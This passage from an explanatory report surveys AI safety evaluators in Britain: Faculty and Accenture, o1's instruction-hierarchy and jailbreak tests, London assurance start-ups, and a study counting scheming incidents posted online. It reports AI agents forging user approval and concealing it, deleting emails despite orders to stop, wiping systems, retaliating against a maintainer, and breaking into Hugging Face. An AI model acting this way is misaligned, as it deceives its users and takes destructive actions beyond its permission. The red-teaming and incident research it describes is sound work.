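Nightingale expects that Apollo will have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. The agreement allows for this by requiring both of Apollo's reports to list the questions it could not assess.

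## Faculty and its sale to Accenture

Apollo began with safety research and later built a business to help pay for it, whereas Faculty was a business before it had a safety team. That team was one part of a firm that employed about 400 people by January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026).

Faculty's best-known public project was the National Health Service's Early Warning System, which forecast demand on hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. A hospital can run short of beds if such a forecast is too low, or postpone operations unnecessarily if it is too high, so staff need some idea of the reasons for the system's predictions.

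As part of Faculty's early safety research, its researchers published a method in 2020 for measuring how much a model relies on a particular input, such as a patient's age. A common way to measure this is to swap in ages from other patients' records and see how the prediction changes. But this can produce impossible patients, such as a ten-year-old with decades of heart disease, and the model's predictions for them reveal little about how it treats real ones. Faculty's method compares only realistic combinations.

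### Red-teaming for OpenAI

Faculty's testing for frontier developers is much harder to assess. Its website quotes Sam Altman thanking the company for contributing to OpenAI's red-teaming and calling it a "natural and wonderful partner". Accenture describes Faculty as a recognised expert in testing models for leading AI companies. Neither statement mentions a specific model, risk or result, so they show that Faculty did the work but not how well.

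*Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes OpenAI's general process for outside red-teaming, in which OpenAI defines the scope, selects the testers, decides which models they can use and sets the format of their final reports. For o1, OpenAI asked several organisations and individuals to look for any new risks the model might pose in their own fields.

OpenAI says the testers of o1 could use several checkpoints with different safeguards. They got access to the full o1 in October 2024, and OpenAI published the system card, its safety report on the model, on 5 December, so they had about two months at most to test it.

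Early checkpoints help with red-teaming as well as with tests for scheming. Suppose an early checkpoint gives useful answers to 60 of 100 questions about making malicious software, and the finished model answers three. Someone who tested only the finished model would not know whether it was unable to answer the rest or was refusing to. If it was refusing, a new trick might make it answer them.

Getting past a safeguard once shows that it can fail, but not how often. To measure how often it fails, a developer can turn successful attacks into a standard test and run it on each new model. OpenAI (2024) did this with o1, using attacks from human red-teamers as one of four tests of whether users could talk the model into answering harmful requests.

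OpenAI's own tests of o1 also included a simpler one, which checked whether a user could talk the model out of a rule. OpenAI set o1 up as a maths tutor and told it not to give away the answer to a problem. A user message then tried to trick it into doing so, and the model passed if it withheld the answer.

In half of these tests the rule was in the system message, which o1 should put above all other instructions. In the other half it was in the developer message, which comes from the business using the model and ranks second. In a related test, testers used the system message to tell the model never to output a certain phrase, then tried to extract the phrase through a lower-ranking message.

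| Test | GPT-4o passed | o1 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor, rule in the system message | 33% | 95% |
| Tutor, rule in the developer message | 58% | 92% |
| Forbidden phrase, trick in the user's message | 74% | 91% |
| Forbidden phrase, trick in the developer message | 82% | 70% |

As a tutor, o1 was far harder to trick than GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model. But it did worse when the trick to extract the phrase came from the developer message. Businesses that build on o1 write that message themselves, so a malicious one might be able to override a rule that an ordinary user could not.

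When a developer commissions testing before release, it can still fix what the testers find. But it also chooses the question they investigate and influences what the public learns. OpenAI publishes summaries of outside assessments in its system cards and lets assessors publish more detailed work once OpenAI has reviewed it for confidentiality and accuracy.

Neither restriction applies to research a firm does on its own account, such as Faculty's work on its method for explaining predictions, which involved no developer's secrets. To test a frontier model this way, though, Faculty would usually have to wait until the model was on sale, when any flaw could already be causing harm. It would also have to pay for the work itself.

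### Political connections and defence work

Faculty's links to the Conservative government drew criticism during the pandemic. In 2016, under an earlier name, the firm had worked for Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. Marc Warner's brother Ben also worked on the campaign and later became an adviser to Boris Johnson in Downing Street. Faculty was winning government contracts at the same time, which made people suspect favouritism.

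Faculty answered that it had won its contracts through the proper procurement process. But during the pandemic the rules allowed departments to buy urgently without competition, so a contract could comply with them and still go to a firm with friends in government. Family and campaign ties do not, however, prove that any particular contract was improper.

A different objection concerns Faculty's defence work, which has included AI for military drones. Bloomberg calls Faculty a rival to Palantir, an American data company known for its work with armed forces and intelligence agencies. In 2025, Faculty said that it followed the Ministry of Defence's ethical guidelines and wanted to make defence systems safer and more robust, but cited confidentiality when a journalist asked whether any of the drones could use lethal force.

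That answer will not reassure people who oppose autonomous weapons, but building software for the armed forces doesn't make Faculty a worse judge of whether a chatbot can be tricked. A conflict of interest is more likely to come from the rest of its business, since Faculty earns most of its money when organisations adopt AI, and frightening test results could put them off. That conflict grew much larger when Accenture bought the firm.

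### The sale

Accenture, which has about 799,000 employees, agreed to buy Faculty on 6 January 2026 and completed the purchase on 16 March. The companies did not disclose the terms. StartupTalky's *Accenture Completes Acquisition of UK AI Firm Faculty and Names New CTO* (2026) mentions industry reports of a value near $1 billion, which neither company has confirmed.

According to Bloomberg, Accenture was trying to recast itself as a leader in AI when it bought Faculty, and it planned to offer clients Faculty's product Frontier, which brings together a company's data. Accenture made Warner its chief technology officer and gave him a seat on its Global Management Committee, while he remained chief executive of Faculty.

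Faculty's safety work expanded after the sale, though the takeover could easily have ended it, since a consultancy can earn more by installing AI than by testing it. On 18 September, six months after the sale, Anthropic announced that Accenture evaluators, led by Faculty, would work inside the company to red-team models, test safeguards and assess alignment.

Under Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to staff. If Anthropic promised to fix a flaw before release, for example, the evaluators could check whether it had done so and ask the engineers about it. An outside red-teamer could only test the next version for the same flaw.

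Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. That figure is each company's expected total spending, not the value of a contract with Faculty. Accenture promised a dedicated team but did not say how large it would be.

### Does Faculty still count as independent?

Faculty still meets the basic definition of an independent organisation because no AI developer, university or government owns it. Accenture sells frontier models but does not train them. Selling them matters much more for an evaluator than for a firm that writes forecasting software.

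In December 2025, a month before it agreed to buy Faculty, Accenture expanded its commercial partnership with Anthropic. According to Accenture, the two companies planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Anthropic's Claude models and to develop products together for banks, hospitals and governments. Tens of thousands of Accenture's programmers would use the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this the company's largest deployment so far. Stanciuc (2026) drew attention to this overlap in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* when Anthropic chose the firm.

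Suppose Faculty found that a new Claude model sometimes hid its mistakes, just as Accenture's consultants were about to install it at a bank. A critical report could delay the project and embarrass the consultants who had recommended the model. Faculty's evaluators could feel pressure to soften the report even if nobody at Accenture told them to, because they would know it might hurt their employer's business. Warner would be in an especially awkward position because he would have responsibilities for both the evaluation and Accenture's wider technology business.

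Accountants have had this problem before. Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and failed to stop a huge accounting fraud there. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm, but it broke away before the scandal.

On the day of the Anthropic announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on embedded evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports their three minimum conditions: frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, they should not do other significant business with it, and its payment should not depend on its findings. Faculty meets the first condition, and nothing in the announcement suggests that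 it breaks the third. Faculty clearly fails the second if Accenture's business counts as its own, which seems reasonable for a parent company.

Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. It said the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund, but that the work was too urgent to wait. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the agreement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can appoint other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

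Accenture's size is the best argument in its favour. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its revenue. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, whereas a small evaluator might go out of business. But the evaluation fees are only part of Accenture's relationship with Anthropic, and it would have far more to lose if the two fell out over Claude.

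Faculty would be in a stronger position if it evaluated a developer whose models Accenture does not sell. OpenAI may not qualify, because Accenture announced a similar commercial deal with it about a week before its deal with Anthropic, according to Business Insider.

METR, a Californian nonprofit that also evaluates frontier models, takes no money from AI companies or their executives. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company computers and access to internal systems. They may publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can remove information in a few narrow categories. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Accenture would need at least as strict a barrier between Faculty's evaluators and the consultants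 who sell Claude.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked with or for the developers, so personal ties are hard to avoid. Accenture's sales partnership is easier to avoid, because Anthropic could have chosen a firm that does not sell its models.

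Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison fits METR better than Faculty because a bank examiner works for a regulator, which does not sell the bank's products. Neither METR nor Faculty has a regulator's legal powers.

It is still unclear how much Faculty will be free to publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those at the highest level also get access like an employee's.

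In mid-October METR was the only evaluator at the highest level. Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, but did not give Faculty's level. If Faculty starts at the lowest level, Anthropic will be able to block its reports.

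## London start-ups in assurance, interpretability and red-teaming

London has a growing number of start-ups that sell only testing. Losing a testing contract might put one of them out of business, while Accenture could absorb the loss. Most of their known customers are organisations that use AI, such as banks, insurers and government departments, so the start-ups depend less on frontier developers than Apollo or Faculty do.

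| Firm | Founders | What it sells | Known funding | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advai | Chris Jefferson, David Sully | Stress tests of AI systems | Public research grant | London |
| Holistic AI | Adriano Koshiyama, Emre Kazim | Auditing and governance software | Mozilla Ventures; total unclear | California; began in London |
| Mindgard | Peter Garraghan, Neeraj Suri, Steve Street | Automated red-teaming | About $42 million | London and Boston; began in Lancaster |
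| Leap Labs | Jessica Rumbelow, Jugal Patel | Interpretability, now applied to scientific data | $195,000 grant, then venture capital | London |
| Geordie AI | Henry Comfort, Benji Weber, Hanah Darley | Security and governance for AI agents | $36.5 million | London |
| HelmGuard | John Daley, Jack Miller | Risk and compliance software | $7.3 million seed round | London |
| AI Score | Alex Harland, Benita Tibb | Tracking and control of a company's AI use | $6.4 million | London |

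### Holistic AI and the bias audit

Holistic AI began at University College London, where Koshiyama and Kazim were researchers in different disciplines. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) dates the company to 2020 and lists its headquarters as California. Its software finds the AI systems a business is using, including any that staff adopted without permission, then audits them and checks them against regulations. The company says Unilever, Siemens and Starling Bank use its software.

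Mozilla Ventures, a fund linked to the maker of the Firefox browser, has invested in it. Larger claims about its funding are unreliable. SignalBase's *Revolutionizing AI Governance* reports that it has raised $300 million, while AI Expert Network reports that it is still trying to raise $200 million.

One common audit compares how often a system makes mistakes about different groups of people. Suppose an employer uses AI to screen 1,500 job applicants, and human reviewers then decide who was really qualified.

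| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 100 |
| Qualified but rejected | 40 (10%) | 25 (25%) |
| Unqualified applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Unqualified but accepted | 60 (10%) | 20 (5%) |
| All errors | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 45 of 500 (9%) |

The system is slightly more accurate overall for group B, but it wrongly rejects qualified people from group B two and a half times as often. An auditor who checked only overall accuracy would miss this.

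The auditor also has to rule out chance. With 100 qualified applicants in group B, a gap this large is very unlikely to be luck. If there had been only eight and the system had rejected two, the rejection rate would still be 25%, but a system with a true rate of 10% would reject at least two of eight about one time in five.

The audit's figures aren't enough to decide how to fix the problem. The employer could lower the pass mark for group B until the system rejected only 10% of its qualified applicants, but the system would then accept more unqualified ones, and using different pass marks for different groups might be unlawful. The audit also depends on the human reviewers, who will mark wrongful rejections as correct if they share the system's bias.

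British police have bought this kind of testing. They asked the National Physical Laboratory to check live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company, according to *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026).

### Mindgard and automated red-teaming

Garraghan, Suri and Street founded Mindgard at Lancaster University in 2022. By 2023 it was based in London and had raised £3 million, according to UKTN's *Lancaster spinout Mindgard gets £3m for AI security tools* (2023). Lancaster University said at the time that the intelligence community was already using Mindgard's software.

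Mindgard then raised $8 million, when it had 15 staff. Digital Watch's *Mindgard secures funding to tackle AI vulnerabilities* reported that the company planned to enter the American market but keep its engineers in London. Mindgard has since raised another $30 million in a round led by the American firm Album VC, according to Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company*. James Brear became chief executive in 2025, and Garraghan, the former chief executive, is now chief science officer. Mindgard lists large American companies as "design partners" (customers that help shape a product) in 2026, but its list of milestones includes no frontier developer.

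Mindgard's software tests an AI system while it is running, using a library of known threats. A simplified run on a bank's customer-service assistant might go like this:

1. The testers write 200 requests that the assistant should refuse, such as requests for another customer's details.
2. Software produces five versions of each request, which makes 1,000 attempts.
3. The assistant answers them all, and a second AI model marks each answer as a pass or a failure. It marks 40 as failures.
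4. People check those 40 and find that 36 are real. They also check 160 of the 960 passes and find two failures that the marking model missed.

Two misses in 160 suggest about 12 in all 960 passes. Adding those to the 36 confirmed failures gives an estimated 48 failures, a rate of 4.8%. Without the human check, the bank would have put the rate at 4%.

Even a 4.8% success rate matters because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.8% chance of success, 50 attempts would have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests work repeatedly, others never do, and a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. The rate is therefore most useful for comparing one version of the assistant with the next.

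After the bank fixes the problems, the testers should include requests that its engineers have never seen. Otherwise the assistant might pass because the engineers had blocked the wordings they had already seen. A perfect score would still leave some doubt, since a threat library contains only the kinds of attack that somebody has already thought of.

### Leap Labs and what a classifier relies on

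Rumbelow was building AI systems for pathology in 2019 when she began to wonder what they had learned from their training data. Existing interpretability methods disappointed her, so she developed her own. In April 2023 she received $195,000 to start an interpretability organisation. ARM Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow* lists the money as a grant for technical AI safety research. She planned to build tools that worked on many kinds of model and to sell commercial versions to pay for long-term research.

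Leap Labs announced itself as the builder of a "universal interpretability engine", which would take in a model and return an explanation that people could read. A classifier that looks for tumours in tissue images shows why a hospital might want one. Suppose it gives an image a 92% chance of containing a tumour. A researcher can cover one part of the image at a time and run the classifier again:

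| Covered part | Tumour score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% |
| Unusual cells | 85% |
| Healthy tissue | 92% |
| Pen mark in the corner | 31% |

The pen mark affects the classifier's score far more than the cells do. Perhaps the pathologists who prepared the training images had marked the suspicious ones, and the classifier learned to detect ink. To check, the researcher could add the same mark to images of healthy tissue. If their scores rise, the classifier is likely to fail in a hospital where nobody marks the slides.

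Covering parts of an image one at a time can be misleading. If an image contains two clusters of unusual cells and either is enough for a high score, covering one with a grey patch will barely change the score, so both will look unimportant. The patch may also make the classifier's output unreliable because the training images contained no such patches. Faculty's method for explaining predictions tries to avoid a similar problem.

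Leap Labs later changed direction and made the Discovery Engine its main product. The system trains a model on a scientific dataset, then uses interpretability to find which relationships the model has learned. According to the paper *The Discovery Engine*, the system needs only hundreds of samples, so it could help in fields where data is expensive. Its first markets were agricultural biology and materials science, according to The AI Conference.

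The company has venture funding and at one point had a team of eight. Extruct AI's *Leap Laboratories Analysis* reports a $3 million round led by Speedinvest in January 2023. The date, at least, is doubtful, because it falls before the grant meant to get the organisation started.

### Advai, Safe Intelligence and robustness

Jefferson and Sully founded Advai in 2020 to test robustness, which is how well a system keeps working when its inputs change. A neural network can recognise an object in one photograph and fail on another that people can't tell apart from the first, because the network relies on fine patterns that people don't notice. Attackers can make such changes deliberately, but dirt on a camera or bad weather can also cause failures.

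In QinetiQ's *TechWatch Live Q&A*, Sully calls Advai's approach "chaos-testing". Conventional testers check for problems they already suspect, such as poor performance in fog, whereas Advai's system searches for inputs that cause failures, so it can find weaknesses nobody suspected. Advai also sells software that summarises the results for managers without technical training.

*Advai*, published by FinTech Connect, lists the company's customers in finance, defence, insurance and the public sector. Advai joined the Frontier AI Taskforce's work in October 2023, and the next month it won public funding for research with the University of York.

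Safe Intelligence, a company from Imperial College London that has raised £4 million, uses verification, which can sometimes prove that there are no failures, while searching for them cannot. For example, a simple classifier might calculate a score of 2a − b from two inputs and approve any case that scores above zero. If a case scores 0.5 and neither input can change by more than 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so it will stay at 0.2 or higher and the case will still be approved.

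A neural network has far more inputs and steps, so the calculation is much harder. The proof also covers only the changes that somebody specified. It works well for "the image gets up to 5% darker" but not for "the user tries to deceive the chatbot", which has no obvious mathematical limit. Imperial College London's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI* says the company's software can also automatically make a model more robust.

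### Monitoring AI agents

The newest London firms mostly sell ways to control AI agents, which can read company records, send messages and use other software. Results from a test before launch may be out of date a month later if the supplier has updated the model or the customer has given the agent new tools.

Geordie AI has raised the most money of the new firms. Balderton Capital led its $30 million round in May 2026, which valued the company at about $180 million, according to calculations in Fortune (2026) based on company filings.

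HelmGuard, whose chief executive used to work at Palantir, began with compliance work. Companies usually check their suppliers by sending questionnaires, which suppliers may answer carelessly or optimistically. HelmGuard's AI agents collect evidence directly from company systems and cite it for a human reviewer. Tech.eu's *HelmGuard raises $7.3M to move compliance beyond paperwork* (2026) reports that HelmGuard plans to add software that evaluates other AI agents while they work. Customers would then rely on one AI system to assess another, so they would need to test HelmGuard's agents as well.

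AI Score, founded in 2025, tracks how staff and agents use AI across a business and gives managers controls over it. Tibb is a former lawyer, and the investor GALLOS Technologies incubated the company before its launch. Tech.eu's *UK startup AI Score raises $5.4M to scale its enterprise AI governance* (2026) reports that the company's September round came ten months after a $1 million investment. Apollo's Watcher competes for some of the same customers.

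### Who buys assurance

Banks are natural customers because they already have risk departments and regulators who may ask how a system reached a decision. The British government found that specialised assurance firms sold mainly to financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. Demand from banks and insurers has also drawn in firms from outside London, including Disseqt AI of Dublin, which tests and monitors AI agents. It is building a London sales team to reach financial institutions, according to CiOL's *Disseqt AI Raises $8 Million to Secure Enterprise AI Agents*.

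The armed forces, intelligence agencies and police buy for different reasons. Karner and colleagues interviewed government representatives and suppliers, who mentioned the high cost of errors and the need to check what AI companies claim about their products. Intelligence agencies adopted AI early, before there were many outside testers, so they built their own teams, which still do most of the work. The armed forces have too few specialists to do that. Police forces often can't describe sensitive work to the whole market, so they return to a handful of companies that have already passed security checks, which makes it harder for a new start-up to win its first contract.

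Frontier developers also buy commercial red-teaming, though the best examples come from outside London. Gray Swan (2026), a Pittsburgh company, says that 11 recent system cards for frontier models, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, cite its testing. Dina (2026) reports in *Schwartz* that Alice, which has raised $140 million, red-teams models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) publishes the most widely used figures on the British market. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied assurance, employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is roughly the value of what they produced minus what they spent on supplies and services from others. Between 47% and 69% of suppliers were in London.

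| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers that also supply assurance | 225 |
| Businesses with assurance among other services | 182 |
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 |
| Companies that use AI and assure it in-house | 33 |

The 84 specialised companies, most of them small, contributed £360 million, just over a third of the total. An earlier government study had found only 17, which suggests fast growth, though some of the increase may come from a more thorough search. The count left out nonprofits, so it would not have included Apollo, which was a nonprofit at the time.

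DSIT combined economic estimates from the consultancy Frontier Economics with a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 30 interviews and focus groups with 35 members of the public. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* projects £6.53 billion by 2035 if the market keeps growing as it did over the previous five years. That is about 18% a year for 11 years, which is a long time for a young industry to grow that fast.

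Ministers now prefer the larger estimate in DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to adopting AI. This would require growth of about 30% a year, so the estimate is better read as a hope than a forecast.

Buyers also have little help in judging quality. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum review which found that 38% of the AI governance tools it reviewed used or recommended measures that could cause harm. DSIT considered certifying firms' methods, but best practice is still changing and certification can be slow and expensive. It chose to start by building a profession, with a code of ethics and agreed skills. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) had also set out options for making assurance a profession. There was still no professional body to set standards when the trade body techUK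 took charge of the industry advisory group for this work, according to its *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

### Does commercial assurance help with severe risks?

Commercial red-teaming is clearly relevant to the misuse of advanced models, because a trick that gets a bank's assistant to reveal private data may also get a frontier model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Firms that test hundreds of ordinary products can discover such tricks early and build better tools for finding them. Frontier model developers have bought from Gray Swan and Alice, which suggests that they find this experience useful.

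However, the standard has to be much higher for severe risks. A bank might accept a 1% failure rate and compensate the customers affected, but a frontier developer can't accept that rate for requests about biological weapons, because an attacker can try thousands of times and one success could be enough to cause a disaster.

Agent monitoring could help with loss of control, because a company that can see what its agents are doing and stop them is better prepared if one begins to act against instructions. Software sold for ordinary reasons, such as preventing leaks, could spread these controls to thousands of businesses that would never pay for research on scheming. But a monitor installed by a bank would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were running in OpenAI's own evaluation.

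The London start-ups are least useful for finding out whether a model is deceptive. They mostly test products from the outside, and DSIT found that outside assurance firms struggle to get access to models and to information about how developers made them. Apollo has far better access than most and still thinks it needs training records. Interpretability also has far to go, since it is much easier to discover that a pen mark affects the tumour classifier's score than to work out why an agent told its supervisor something false.

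Commercial incentives are also poor. DSIT found that most buyers want assurance to protect their reputations. Suppose a test would reduce a bank's yearly chance of a serious failure from 2% to 1%, and the failure would cost the bank £2 million and everyone else £2 billion. The test is worth £20,000 to the bank and about £20 million to society. A bank that considers only its own losses will refuse to pay £100,000 for it. Frontier Economics lists benefits to people other than the buyer among the barriers keeping the market below its potential.

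Customers can also change what a firm works on. Leap Labs started with a safety grant and a plan to fund research through sales, and it now sells tools for scientific discovery. Those tools may be valuable, and better interpretability methods could eventually help safety researchers, but customers in agriculture have no particular reason to pay for safety research.

Regulation could change the incentives by requiring tests for harms to outsiders or by making companies pay for those harms. Public money could also fill some of the gap. DSIT has promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to address the risks of "high-capability AI systems", which could include severe risks. But the fund will focus on eight sectors of the industrial strategy, according to a government answer published by UK Parliament, and DSIT may also use it for pilot projects that encourage businesses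 to adopt AI. The fund equals about 3% of what the specialised firms added to the economy in a year, so it would have little effect on severe risks if most of it went to ordinary business uses.

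## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a think tank that tries to influence decisions such as whether public money for testing AI goes to severe risks or to ordinary business uses. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded it under the name Alpenglow. According to CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival, Dannreuther had worked in seven government departments, including the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government.

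The Centre works on AI, biological threats and the government's general handling of extreme risks. These subjects overlap, since an AI model might help someone make a dangerous pathogen. They also share a political problem. Preparing for a disaster costs money now, and ministers get little credit when nothing happens. A disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year has about a 10% chance of happening during a five-year parliament but a 64% chance over 50 years, so a government that thinks only about its own term will prepare too little.

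### How it works on government

The Centre advises officials privately, publishes recommendations and places specialists in government departments. Private advice is most useful while officials can still change a draft and admit what they don't understand. They would probably not show a draft to an organisation that might attack it publicly, so the Centre has good reason to avoid ControlAI's public style of lobbying.

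Before the Bletchley Park summit, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience worked on CETaS's *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for British policymakers. CETaS is a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, so the guide carried more authority than it would have if a small think tank had published it alone.

On a secondment, a specialist works inside a department for a fixed period, under its managers. Suppose officials are drafting rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA, and plan to check only long sequences. A secondee who knows the industry could warn them that a buyer might order short pieces and join them. The department gets expertise it lacks, but the secondee may bring their employer's priorities.

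### What became of *Future Proof*

The Centre's best-known report, *Future Proof*, came out in June 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mercer and Dannreuther wrote it with the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and eight other specialists. Ministers adopted some of its recommendations in part, or achieved a similar result by other means.

| Recommendation | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
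| Appoint a chief risk officer for the whole government | Created a head of resilience under its 2022 resilience framework | Partly adopted |
| Set up an independent institute on extreme risks | Had set up no such institute by 2025 | Not adopted |
| Screen all DNA orders for dangerous pathogens | Published voluntary guidance in October 2024 | Partly adopted |
| Keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons | Promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use them | Partly adopted |
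| Bring more technical AI experts into government | Recruited researchers to the body that became AISI, from 2023 | Adopted by another route |

The differences in wording matter because a promise of human control over nuclear weapons still allows AI to analyse the warnings that a prime minister relies on. Similarly, if screening is voluntary, someone planning an attack can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

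Even where the government did what the Centre had asked, it may have had other reasons. Britain made the nuclear promise jointly with the United States and France, and it set up its AI testing body after ChatGPT had made AI a political priority. The resilience post is better evidence of the Centre's influence. In December 2021, six months after *Future Proof*, a House of Lords committee also called for a government chief risk officer, and ministers created a similar post the following year. But the pandemic had just exposed serious failures in planning, so other people could easily have reached the same conclusion.

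### The proposal for AI incident reporting

In 2024 the Centre proposed a national system for reporting AI incidents. Verdict, a technology news site, reports that the Centre timed the proposal for the weeks before July's general election, hoping that the next government would adopt it.

Airlines and hospitals already report accidents and near misses to authorities that investigate them. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, argued that Britain needed something similar for AI because ministers might otherwise learn about new dangers from the news. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014. He was especially concerned about four kinds of incident:

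- failures of highly capable models, including AI agents that act against instructions;
- mistakes by AI in public services, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits;
- deliberate misuse, such as work on biological weapons;
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, such as the system that encouraged a Belgian man to end his life in 2023.

Government bodies would be the first to report incidents involving their own use of AI. Shaffer Shane suggested adding incidents to an existing standard under which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. If a council's AI system wrongly stopped 300 people's housing benefit, for example, the council would report it, and a central team could check whether other councils used the same system.

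The central team would be based in DSIT. It would investigate incidents and might run a pilot database, which could eventually take reports from all British regulators. DSIT would also ask regulators and outside experts where the worst gaps were. These first steps were cheap and placed no immediate duty on AI developers, so ministers could have begun without a new law.

More than two years later, Britain still seems to have no general system of this kind. In August 2026 the Loss of Control Observatory, the Centre's project for tracking real incidents, was calling on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious cases, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services and large data centres to report serious cyber incidents. This requirement might cover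 an AI agent that broke into a hospital network, but not a chatbot that encouraged someone to kill themselves.

The Centre also studied how Britain would respond after an incident. Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, describes its September 2025 report on security incidents such as disruption to critical infrastructure or misuse by malicious actors. Emergency powers like those in ControlAI's shutdown amendment would be of little use if ministers learned of an emergency too late. Even the European Union's AI Act, which requires serious incidents to be reported, allows between two and 15 days.

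### Collecting incidents from social media

The Centre had no official reports to draw on, so it used what users had posted online. AISI, whose researchers had criticised laboratory studies of scheming, funded the work.

For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 with screenshots of AI systems at work or links to shared chatbot conversations. They then narrowed down the results in stages.

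| Stage | What stayed in | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or chat link | 3,391,950 posts |
| First screening | Posts that a cheap language model flagged as possible evidence | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 posts |
| Removing duplicates and experiments | Separate incidents in real use | 698 incidents |

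To score 5, a post had to contain clear evidence of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, and an innocent explanation had to be less plausible. But the evidence could be incomplete and the behaviour minor. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. The Centre would have counted 182 incidents if it had required a score of at least 6, and 30 if it had required at least 7.

The top score, an 8, went to an incident involving matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After the volunteer who maintained it rejected a change proposed by an AI agent, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly tell it to behave this way.

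In another case, Claude wrote a fake message from the user approving the launch of a website, launched the site and then claimed the user had sent the message. This has both parts of scheming, because Claude did something its user had not wanted and tried to hide it. Another agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. The Centre counted this as "scheming-related", though the agent disobeyed openly and so was not scheming.

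The count therefore covers much more than scheming, and Common Dreams, an American news site, misread it when it wrote of "nearly 700 incidents of scheming". The worst losses were also the hardest to call scheming, because the AI tools involved may simply have made terrible mistakes. An AI coding tool at Amazon caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating a computing environment, and Claude Code wiped a system holding two and a half years of students' work. The Centre found no catastrophic scheming. It also found no sandbagging, which it attributed to that behaviour being specific to tests.

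### How far to trust the count

The Centre used Claude Opus 4.6 to score 183,420 posts, which were too many for people to read carefully. To check the model, two experts scored 52 posts. Agreement between the experts was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between the model and the experts' combined judgement was 0.77.

That is a good result, but 52 posts are too few to rule out a small error rate, which would matter because real incidents are so rare. If the model wrongly gave a 5 or more to just one in every 1,000 posts, it would produce about 180 false alarms, a fifth of the 895 reports. The researchers themselves mostly read posts that had the highest scores or described particular behaviours, so they could have missed many such mistakes near the threshold. Users can also fake screenshots, though not links to shared conversations.

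The Centre found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold. More talk about AI can't explain all of the increase, and neither can a constant error rate, since false alarms would have grown only as fast as the posts.

Wider use of AI agents might explain the increase, though. Developers released several new agents and coding models during those months. Suppose one session in a million produces an incident that somebody posts. If monthly sessions grow from 65 million to 319 million, the monthly count rises from 65 to 319 even though the agents behave exactly as before. Only the developers know how many sessions there were. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method cannot reliably show whether models are becoming more inclined to scheme.

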